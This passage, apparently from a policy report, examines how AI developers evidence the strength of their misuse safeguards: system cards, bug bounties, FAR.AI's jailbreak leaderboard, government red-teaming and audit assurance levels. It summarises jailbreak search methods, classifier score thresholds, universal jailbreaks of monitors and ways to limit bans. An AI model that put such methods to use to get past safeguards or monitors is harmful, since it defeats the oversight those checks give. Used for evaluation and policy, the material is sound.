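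Anthropic also wrote in the statement that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak of concern "that led to a harmful result". This at first seems to conflict with a result in the card that the statement does not mention. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic had hired, had found a way to make a model behind the Fable 5 safeguards exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Both accounts can be true, because the model was Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, and the test caused no real harm.

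Press coverage left out more detail. Quartz (2026) reported thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK institute and third parties, "none of which found a universal jailbreak". It did not mention the institute's progress or that Anthropic's count of those hours included work by its own teams.

The most useful claim, which got the least attention, was Anthropic's statement in the card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic gave no number of days in the launch post. The claim specifies a degree of robustness, so a test could contradict it, and it is consistent with what the institute and Trajectory Labs found.

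### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI report

OpenAI's best-documented figures cover a different layer of protection, the model's refusal training. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model without its production safeguards, so the results don't cover the classifiers. One test uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models. Half come from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, which helps to show whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks. A second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. If an attacker has ten attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all ten.

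In a separate post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be real, but part of it could come from the choice of prompts. The Astra card acknowledges that the attacker models designed the fixed set of prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models should be expected to do badly on it. The 91.5% also can't be compared with Anthropic's 5%, because OpenAI counted refusals by an unprotected model, while Anthropic counted tasks completed on a system with its classifiers on.

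For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reported using over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of an older Nvidia chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures how much computing the company used, but not how many jailbreaks it found or how many remained. The searches did not rule out further discoveries, since the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August was of GPT-5.6 Sol.

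Outside tests of OpenAI's models have sometimes produced less favorable results than the company's own. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on safeguards and on threat modelling, which sets out who might attack and how. An outside report, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes asking the model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers carry out on orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Every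 version with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A system card that gave only the final figures would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned that refusals on this task had for a time depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

Google DeepMind publishes its evidence in reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. On its website, the company promises the "full results" of its evaluations along with its mitigation plans. A plan describes the safeguards a developer intends to use, but readers still need test results to know whether they work. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. Evaluating how dangerous a model might be in these areas does not show how well its safeguards hold.

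xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, likewise separates tests of malicious use from tests of dangerous capability. It also raises a question of configuration, because customers can run Grok 4.20 either as a single agent or as several working together, and a result for one mode need not hold for the other. In its card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) disclosed that it had run every evaluation on a "near-final" version. Such a version may behave almost exactly like the released one, but readers have to take the developer's word for it.

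The companies differed more starkly in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared four developers soon after each had conceded that its best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though neither had made a complete safety case. Google DeepMind reported almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI said that it had "filters" without explaining them, and reported that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, but he allowed that the filters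 might be narrow by design.

### Whether silence gives a weak developer away

A well-known economic argument suggests that regulators need not worry much about such gaps. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies with good products will voluntarily reveal their quality, and that buyers will rightly take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose that developers' safeguards withstand expert attack for anywhere between 0 and 100 hours, with every value equally likely. If nobody publishes a figure, customers assume 50 hours for everyone, so developers above 50 gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst have no reason to speak. The argument depends on five premises:

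1. Each developer knows how strong its safeguards are.
2. It can prove its figure, or at least cannot get away with a false one.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. The audience knows that the developer has a figure.
5. The audience assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent.

In George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, sellers cannot prove that their cars are good, so buyers will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, the average price falls, and the market may end up with almost nothing but bad cars. A developer that could not prove its safeguards work would get no more credit for building an expensive classifier than a rival would for claiming to have one, so it would have a reason to spend less on safeguards.

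Developers know more than anyone else about their safeguards, but they can still be wrong, as Anthropic was about its contractors' traffic. Proving their claims to outsiders is a bigger problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these relied on internal test software, large amounts of computing power or configurations unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at the other companies. A bug bounty is harder to repeat than a benchmark, since its results depend on who took part.

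Developers still risk consequences if they exaggerate. Some false statements carry legal penalties, and anyone who publishes a working universal jailbreak can embarrass a company that claimed there were none. These risks give developers a reason to hedge, as Anthropic did at launch when it said that complete prevention was probably impossible. But a jailbreak found later does little to show whether a developer described its earlier tests fairly.

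To publish, a developer also has to pay for the testing, and describing it may help attackers. Candour can hurt the developer's reputation too, since a company that reports two narrow jailbreaks can look worse than one that reports nothing. Even a modest drawback stops the process early. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 hours from its figure, every developer below 20 hours stays silent, because customers assume the silent group averages 10 hours and nobody in it can do better by publishing.

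The audience often doesn't know whether a result exists. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, for reasons unrelated to the strength of their safeguards, and customers cannot tell which half. Silence is then only weak evidence of a bad result. By the same arithmetic, a developer that ran the test and scored below about 41 hours would do better to withhold the result, because customers would think it might never have run the test. Published safeguard evidence looks much more like this case than like the original model, since outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran.

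Outsiders can notice a missing document more easily than a missing test. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, the critics cited by Fortune (2025) objected mainly that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a short card, which one governance expert called meagre, according to Fortune, and a spokesperson said that a fuller report would come "once per model family". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. Each company had an explanation that did not involve weak safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to assume that a missing or thin report means the safeguards are weak.

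Stein-Perlman's 2025 findings partly support Grossman and Milgrom, since the companies with better evidence had published more of it. But the others kept releasing models, and the later coverage of Fable 5 suggests that even an attentive audience may not notice when a qualification is dropped. The voluntary system seems to get documents published but do little to ensure that they are complete.

### Commitments made in advance

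A developer can give up some of its discretion by committing to tests and thresholds before it sees the results. The natural place for these commitments is its safety framework, the policy that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored what twelve companies promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so that readers could dispute individual judgements.

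Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards cannot fully explain the low scores.

Risk treatment is the part of the study closest to misuse safeguards. It covers protections for released models, security against theft, and checks that these measures work. The median score was 21%, and combining the best existing practices would have raised it to 54%. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to set a measurable level of protection for each level of danger, and to be required to meet it once that danger level was reached. They found that most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Independent checking was especially weak, with seven of the twelve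 companies scoring zero on internal audit.

These scores rate written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The criteria mostly record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Written promises still matter a great deal to outsiders trying to verify a claim, because they can't use a framework to judge whether a published test result was good enough unless it specifies how much resistance a safeguard must show. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and recommended change logs so that readers could tell reasonable updates from retreats.

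### Redaction and confidential disclosure

Developers have a good reason to omit some details from their reports. Much of the effort in jailbreaking a model goes into finding an attack that works, so publishing a transcript of a successful one would spare other attackers that effort. Even partial results can help them. If Trajectory Labs had published its Firefox method in full, the next attacker might have needed less than five days.

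That argument is a much stronger reason to withhold methods than to withhold counts. An attacker gains little from learning that testers found two narrow jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, or that a repair took three weeks. In the June card, Anthropic gave the number of successful bounty attempts and described the methods only in general terms, which shows that a developer can publish counts without detailed methods. Its February Risk Report had omitted such counts.

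Where the details really are dangerous, the developer can show them to a third-party assessor in confidence. Several companies already do something like this. Anthropic let the UK institute attack the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards however it chose. The institute began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, in what OpenAI has described as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. SecureBio received unreleased versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised selected US government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards. It also said it would share the fixes it made after significant jailbreaks so that those partners could test them too.

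Confidential access addresses the concern about helping attackers, but the public still depends on whoever reports the conclusion. Anthropic wrote in June that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It did not say how long they had tested, what they had tried or what they had found. The UK institute's account in the system card is a few paragraphs long and reveals no attack method, but it includes how long the testers took, how far they got and why nobody should use the result to rank models. Assessors can write summaries like this without revealing dangerous details, provided the developer does not control the wording.

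## Testing a released product from outside

Anyone with a customer account can attack a developer's safeguards without asking the developer first. They test the real product, with whatever classifiers and thresholds are running that day, and they decide which questions to ask, when to stop and what to publish.

The choice of questions matters because developers mostly test for the harms on their own lists. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes testers who posed in late 2025 as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. On average across the chatbots, about 75% of responses gave "actionable assistance". These attacks require no pathogen or software exploit, so developers' published tests of biological and cyber safeguards would reveal little about whether a chatbot helps plan them.

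Outside testers can also hide who they are. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The chatbots refused at first, but the testers eventually got information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to show how often this would happen, but the companies could not prepare for them or treat the testers differently from other customers.

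### How FAR.AI compared four models

One team with ordinary access can also run the same attacks on several companies' products, which developers rarely do. For the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team began with 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add pressure or context, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote the public techniques because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Software then combined the techniques. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million valid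 ones, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

The test set contains 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use, with no hint of the user's intentions, while the other half make the harmful purpose plain. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where industry has legitimate uses for much of the same knowledge.

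Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight goals in a field. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field. Three automated graders scored each answer on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success.

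FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly true. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models, and it screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting, which should have made those two easier to break.

### What a jailbreak costs

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
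|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The red-teamer had not tailored their combinations to any particular model.

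The average costs for Grok and Gemini are what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By this measure, Grok's weakest field was cyber, at $24 per universal jailbreak, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimated that attacker's expected cost:

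*cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N × d*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass a quick screen of eight requests. The attacker then tests those combinations on 103 requests in total, enough to be statistically confident that a method clears the 75% bar. *N* is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before confirming one, and *d*, which is at least 1, corrects for near-duplicates. Ten successful variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than any one of ten separate weaknesses.

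In a made-up example, an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the screen, and one in 100 is universal. On average, the attacker tries 100 combinations at 17.5 attempts each, so finding a universal one takes 1,750 attempts and costs $87.50. If near-duplicates double the number of attempts, the cost is $175.

This method puts Grok 4.5 at $102 for chemical requests and $206 for cyber. Cyber was its cheapest field under the simple average, but is now the most expensive of the four that FAR.AI broke. This may be because the simple average counts every near-duplicate as a separate find. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single dollar figure.

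The announcement also overstates one result. It describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information "across every domain we tested", but according to the technical report, neither random nor expert search found a universal jailbreak of that model in biology. Random search also found none in biology for the other three models.

This better result for biology is probably the least certain in the study. In a check against human judgements, the automated graders missed a third of the real biological jailbreaks, the worst rate of any field. If those misses were spread evenly, a method that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot be that even, since the same process found ten universal biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3.

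Those ten were fixed in Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall than in Grok 4.3. So customers can't assume that a newer or more capable model is better protected. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, differences in general capability explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

### A floor and not a certificate

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must resist known or easily discovered versions of these attacks in the five fields. Each weakness FAR.AI found is to a class of attack that other developers already defend against in their products, so the developer of a model that fails could have made it more secure with publicly described methods. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

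Passing is much weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may be far lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that.

The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, the kind most likely to succeed against strong safeguards. Each adaptive attack needs its own search against the live model, and Timm and colleagues had too many combinations and goals to run all those searches.

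FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but the models in its July results are already an older generation. More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, the security company that worked with Anthropic on its bug bounty. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of breaking the biological safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be combined with FAR.AI's results to show a trend, because Gray Swan measures how often single attempts succeed, while FAR.AI counts reusable methods.

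Gray Swan's November competition also shows how much an outside result depends on who is testing. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke a model at least once, for a total of 157,308 breaks, or about 133 each on average. The other three quarters never succeeded, so a customer who hired one of them would have received a report of no successful attacks.

### What a customer's account does not reveal

When an attack fails, an outsider learns little about why. Timm and colleagues could tell whether the programming interface had rejected a request before the model produced any text, or whether the model had written its own refusal. With no jailbreak applied, Fable 5's interface rejected all 360 requests every time. Gemini's rejected nearly all the biological requests and almost none of the others, which is consistent with random search finding a universal jailbreak of Gemini in every field except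 biology. But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak in the chemical field even though its interface let nearly all the chemical requests through, so an early block is evidently not the only defence that works.

An outsider can't see which classifier blocked a request or how close the request came to getting through. An assessor who can read the classifier's scores could tell whether a failed jailbreak needed just one more change of wording or had no chance of working.

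Bans and rate limits cause a different problem. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, which makes a customer look a lot like an attacker. A ban would end the test early, but if the developer exempts the testers, they no longer face one of the safeguards that real attackers do. FAR.AI's cost estimates cover only the price of queries, not the time and money an attacker would lose to closed accounts.

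Judging whether an answer is dangerous may be the hardest part. In the tests that Engadget describes, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence. Such maps may help an attacker, but schools also give them to visitors. Judging answers about weapons is a technical problem, and testers can't follow the instructions in an answer to see if they work. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether they were correct, and the people who checked the graders were red-teamers, not weapons specialists.

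Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, so some of these counted successes may have been useless to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable, and they argue that developers should not rely on it.

Outside tests seem to disagree partly because they define success differently. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Across 15 models, their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Getting a few such answers is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a reusable attack method for Fable 5, but headlines about the two results would give readers very different impressions of Claude.

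### Tests that developers can prepare for

Once testers publish their prompts, developers can train their models to refuse them. Testers partly want this. FAR.AI recommends that developers turn the jailbreaks they find into templates and test every new model against them. But if a developer fixes only the published attacks, its score will improve faster than its safeguards, and later results on the same test will be weaker evidence of robustness.

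Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. FAR.AI withheld some attacks altogether and redacted details of the successful ones. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, and governments, safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers can request a copy. This helps the companies fix the weaknesses without making working jailbreaks public. The next edition will need new attacks, because reusing the old ones would only test whether the companies had acted on the previous report.

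Secrecy also prevents readers from repeating a test. They have to trust FAR.AI or Gray Swan much as they would have to trust a developer, although an outside tester has less to gain from a good result. The industry consortium MLCommons went further and withheld the names of all 39 systems in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. None of the systems handled jailbreak attempts better than ordinary harmful requests. That result is informative about the industry, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two products.

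Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that tests commercial models through the developers' own interfaces. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything does not come first. Four of its five component tests are public, which makes them easier to inspect but also easier to train for.

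### Permission to test

A developer can often stop outsiders from testing its released product, even though anyone can start. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that AI companies' terms of service discouraged independent testing and let the companies close a researcher's account without justification or appeal, or even take legal action. Enforcement varied, and OpenAI's was often lax, but researchers could not know in advance which tests would get them into trouble. In a talk of the same title, Longpre added that some researchers also feared that testing a company would hurt their chances of getting a job there.

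The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a voluntary commitment by developers not to punish clearly defined good-faith research. Some companies had already made this promise to people looking for conventional security flaws, but not to people doing other kinds of research on AI. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for one to the US government, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety research.

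Progress since then has been slow. In February, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which gives companies ready-made terms for authorising good-faith tests. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy of not seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing.

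HackerOne's terms protect researchers only if a developer accepts those terms. The largest developers have more visibly expanded testing by invitation than accepted such terms, using bug bounties and contracts with chosen firms. Invited testers have clear permission, but the developer chooses them, and Longpre objected in the talk that this leaves out other researchers. A general safe harbour would let those researchers test openly, though it would not require a developer to fix what they found.

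## Privileged access for governments and independent assessors

An outsider with a customer's account can see whether an attack worked, but little else. Some developers let chosen outsiders test unreleased versions, switch safeguards off, read classifier scores or question staff. Most of this access is voluntary, and developers decide how much to give. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

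Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort access into black-box, in which assessors send prompts and read answers, white-box, in which they can examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box, which falls in between. Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a real danger, but it creates security problems and demands more of the assessor's staff. Misuse safeguards need finer categories of access, because much of what matters about them lies outside the model.

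### What each kind of access can expose

Each row of the table gives a claim that would be hard to disprove with only the access in the rows above it.

| Access | A false claim it could expose |
|---|---|
| The guarded product | "Nobody has a reusable way past our safeguards." |
| An early prototype | "Testing before launch turned up nothing serious." |
| The model with some or all safeguards off | "If the classifiers failed, the model would still refuse." |
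| Classifier scores and monitors' reasoning | "The attacks we blocked never came close to succeeding." |
| Design documents and internal policies | "Our classifiers aim to stop everything our usage policy forbids." |
| Logs | "The classifiers checked every conversation last year." |
| Staff | "We followed our written procedure before every release." |

Assessors can learn which safeguards prevent misuse by testing a model with some of them switched off. SecureBio could tell how heavily an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra relied on its classifiers only because OpenAI had supplied a version without them. Assessors can also use a model with no safeguards to grade jailbreaks, by comparing the answer a jailbreak produces with the answer the model gives when unguarded.

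An assessor who can see a classifier's scores can tell which failed attacks came close to succeeding. If the classifier blocks anything above 0.50 and an attack scores 0.52, a small change of wording might get it through. Without the scores, the assessor can't distinguish that attack from one that scored 0.99. Some monitors are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and an assessor who can read this reasoning learns what the monitor took into account and what it missed.

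A tester who gets an answer about a toxic industrial chemical cannot tell whether the classifier failed or the developer never meant it to cover that chemical. The developer's internal policy would settle this, but it only describes the intended system, so assessors also need logs to see what actually ran. Logs can also be incomplete. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers for contractors also switched off the logging, so an assessor would have had to notice that conversations were missing, perhaps by comparing the logs with a separate count of traffic.

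Staff can explain what records leave out, such as who overruled a warning and why. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

### The government tests of 2025

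The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had most of these kinds of access when they tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute received prototypes of safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off parts of its protection so the testers could attack one component at a time.

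The work ran in cycles through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute found universal jailbreaks of the monitoring systems, both by hand and with automated attacks, and faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. It described its findings in more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers.

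CAISI studied a different danger, in which an attacker takes over ChatGPT Agent while it is working for someone else. Its experts found two flaws that they at first thought nobody could exploit. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack is weak evidence about misuse safeguards because its victims would have been the agent's users. Still, a shorter test might have ended before CAISI realised that the flaws could be exploited.

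Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both government bodies. The two bodies tested several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it on harder ones. It also shared the design of its safeguards, its records of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content policies and live classifier scores.

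The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness, because it decided that blocking that one disguise would not be enough. The testers also built software that improved a mediocre jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

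Almost everything the public knows about this work comes from the two companies. The UK institute's statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. Neither post includes how long each jailbreak took to find, which is probably what an outsider would most want to know. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities there were, and OpenAI did not say how many of the dozen or more were serious.

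Testing has continued on newer models. In 2026 the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 and made partial progress toward jailbreaking Fable 5, while GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused all of SecureBio's requests. These results don't show whether safeguards are improving, because the testers had different goals. A specialist who spends days on a jailbreak might still succeed against a model that refuses SecureBio's requests. CAISI also extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press.

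### Testers who face no bans

OpenAI turned off account bans for the UK institute. It pointed out that real attackers have neither this exemption nor the institute's inside information, so they would have much more trouble finding the failures the institute could find. By the end of the project, developing a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI therefore believes that monitoring would probably detect anyone else who tried, and that a ban would eventually follow.

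How reassuring this is depends on the number of flags, which OpenAI did not publish. Suppose the testers set off 600 flags while building an attack, and OpenAI normally bans an account after 20. An ordinary attacker would lose 30 accounts, and if each new one took a day to set up, bans would add a month. An attacker who could do four-fifths of the work on a model that nobody monitors would set off only 120 flags and lose six accounts, and someone who bought the finished jailbreak might lose none.

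The argument also depends on monitors that the institute had defeated with universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has since strengthened the monitors, and an attacker would still have to avoid detection while learning how to defeat them. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues proposes that a developer record when it would have banned each exempt tester. Publishing the number of these would-be bans could remove much of the uncertainty.

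If testers with deep access find a jailbreak with the help of classifier scores and without fear of bans, their success may overstate the danger from ordinary customers. But if they fail after weeks of work, that is much better evidence of robustness than a failure by outsiders, who might have succeeded with a little more information.

### New tests and checks of existing evidence

An assessor can run new tests or check the evidence that the developer already has. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls checking existing evidence "confirmation". In confirmation, the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support the developer's conclusions, but does not apply independent methods.

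Assessors who try new attacks on a model can find weaknesses that the developer never looked for, but they need a complete list of the developer's tests to see whether it ran five and published only the best result. That list wouldn't show them how the model responds to attacks nobody has tried. Records can settle other questions too. For instance, a reviewer with the raw records of the Fable 5 bug bounty could have answered the open questions about its participants and hours without prompting the model.

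METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several such checks, though on risks other than misuse. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and noted that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. These were problems with the report's argument, so more testing of the model would not have exposed them.

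METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A reviewer can thus accept a developer's main conclusion but dispute a part of it that affects what the developer should do next.

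### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe a three-week test or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous capabilities; basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
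| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals; safety documents, log samples and staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Possibly several million dollars a year |
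| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a company with ample resources | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

The levels apply to a whole company because an accurate audit of one product can mislead people about its other products. For example, an audit of Anthropic's consumer app might correctly find that the biological classifiers were on. A reader could then wrongly assume the same of the company's product for classified government networks, which did not require them.

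Only AAL-4 fully accounts for the possibility that a company is trying to deceive its auditors. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, but only from a sample, and they assume that the company isn't hiding something elsewhere. At AAL-3, they can look anywhere, so most things are hard to hide, but they still assume that their monitoring tools work as intended. That assumption could be wrong, because a company that owns the computers might be able to feed those tools false data.

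At AAL-4, auditors would also test the verification system itself. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same facts, specialists would take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, where each side must assume the other might cheat.

In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already deliver AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year with some investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

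The higher levels would also help catch honest mistakes. An AAL-2 audit would have caught the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic only if the auditors had happened to sample the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 audit would have covered those platforms from the start, and continuous monitoring might have shown that the classifiers were off.

### Assessors inside the company

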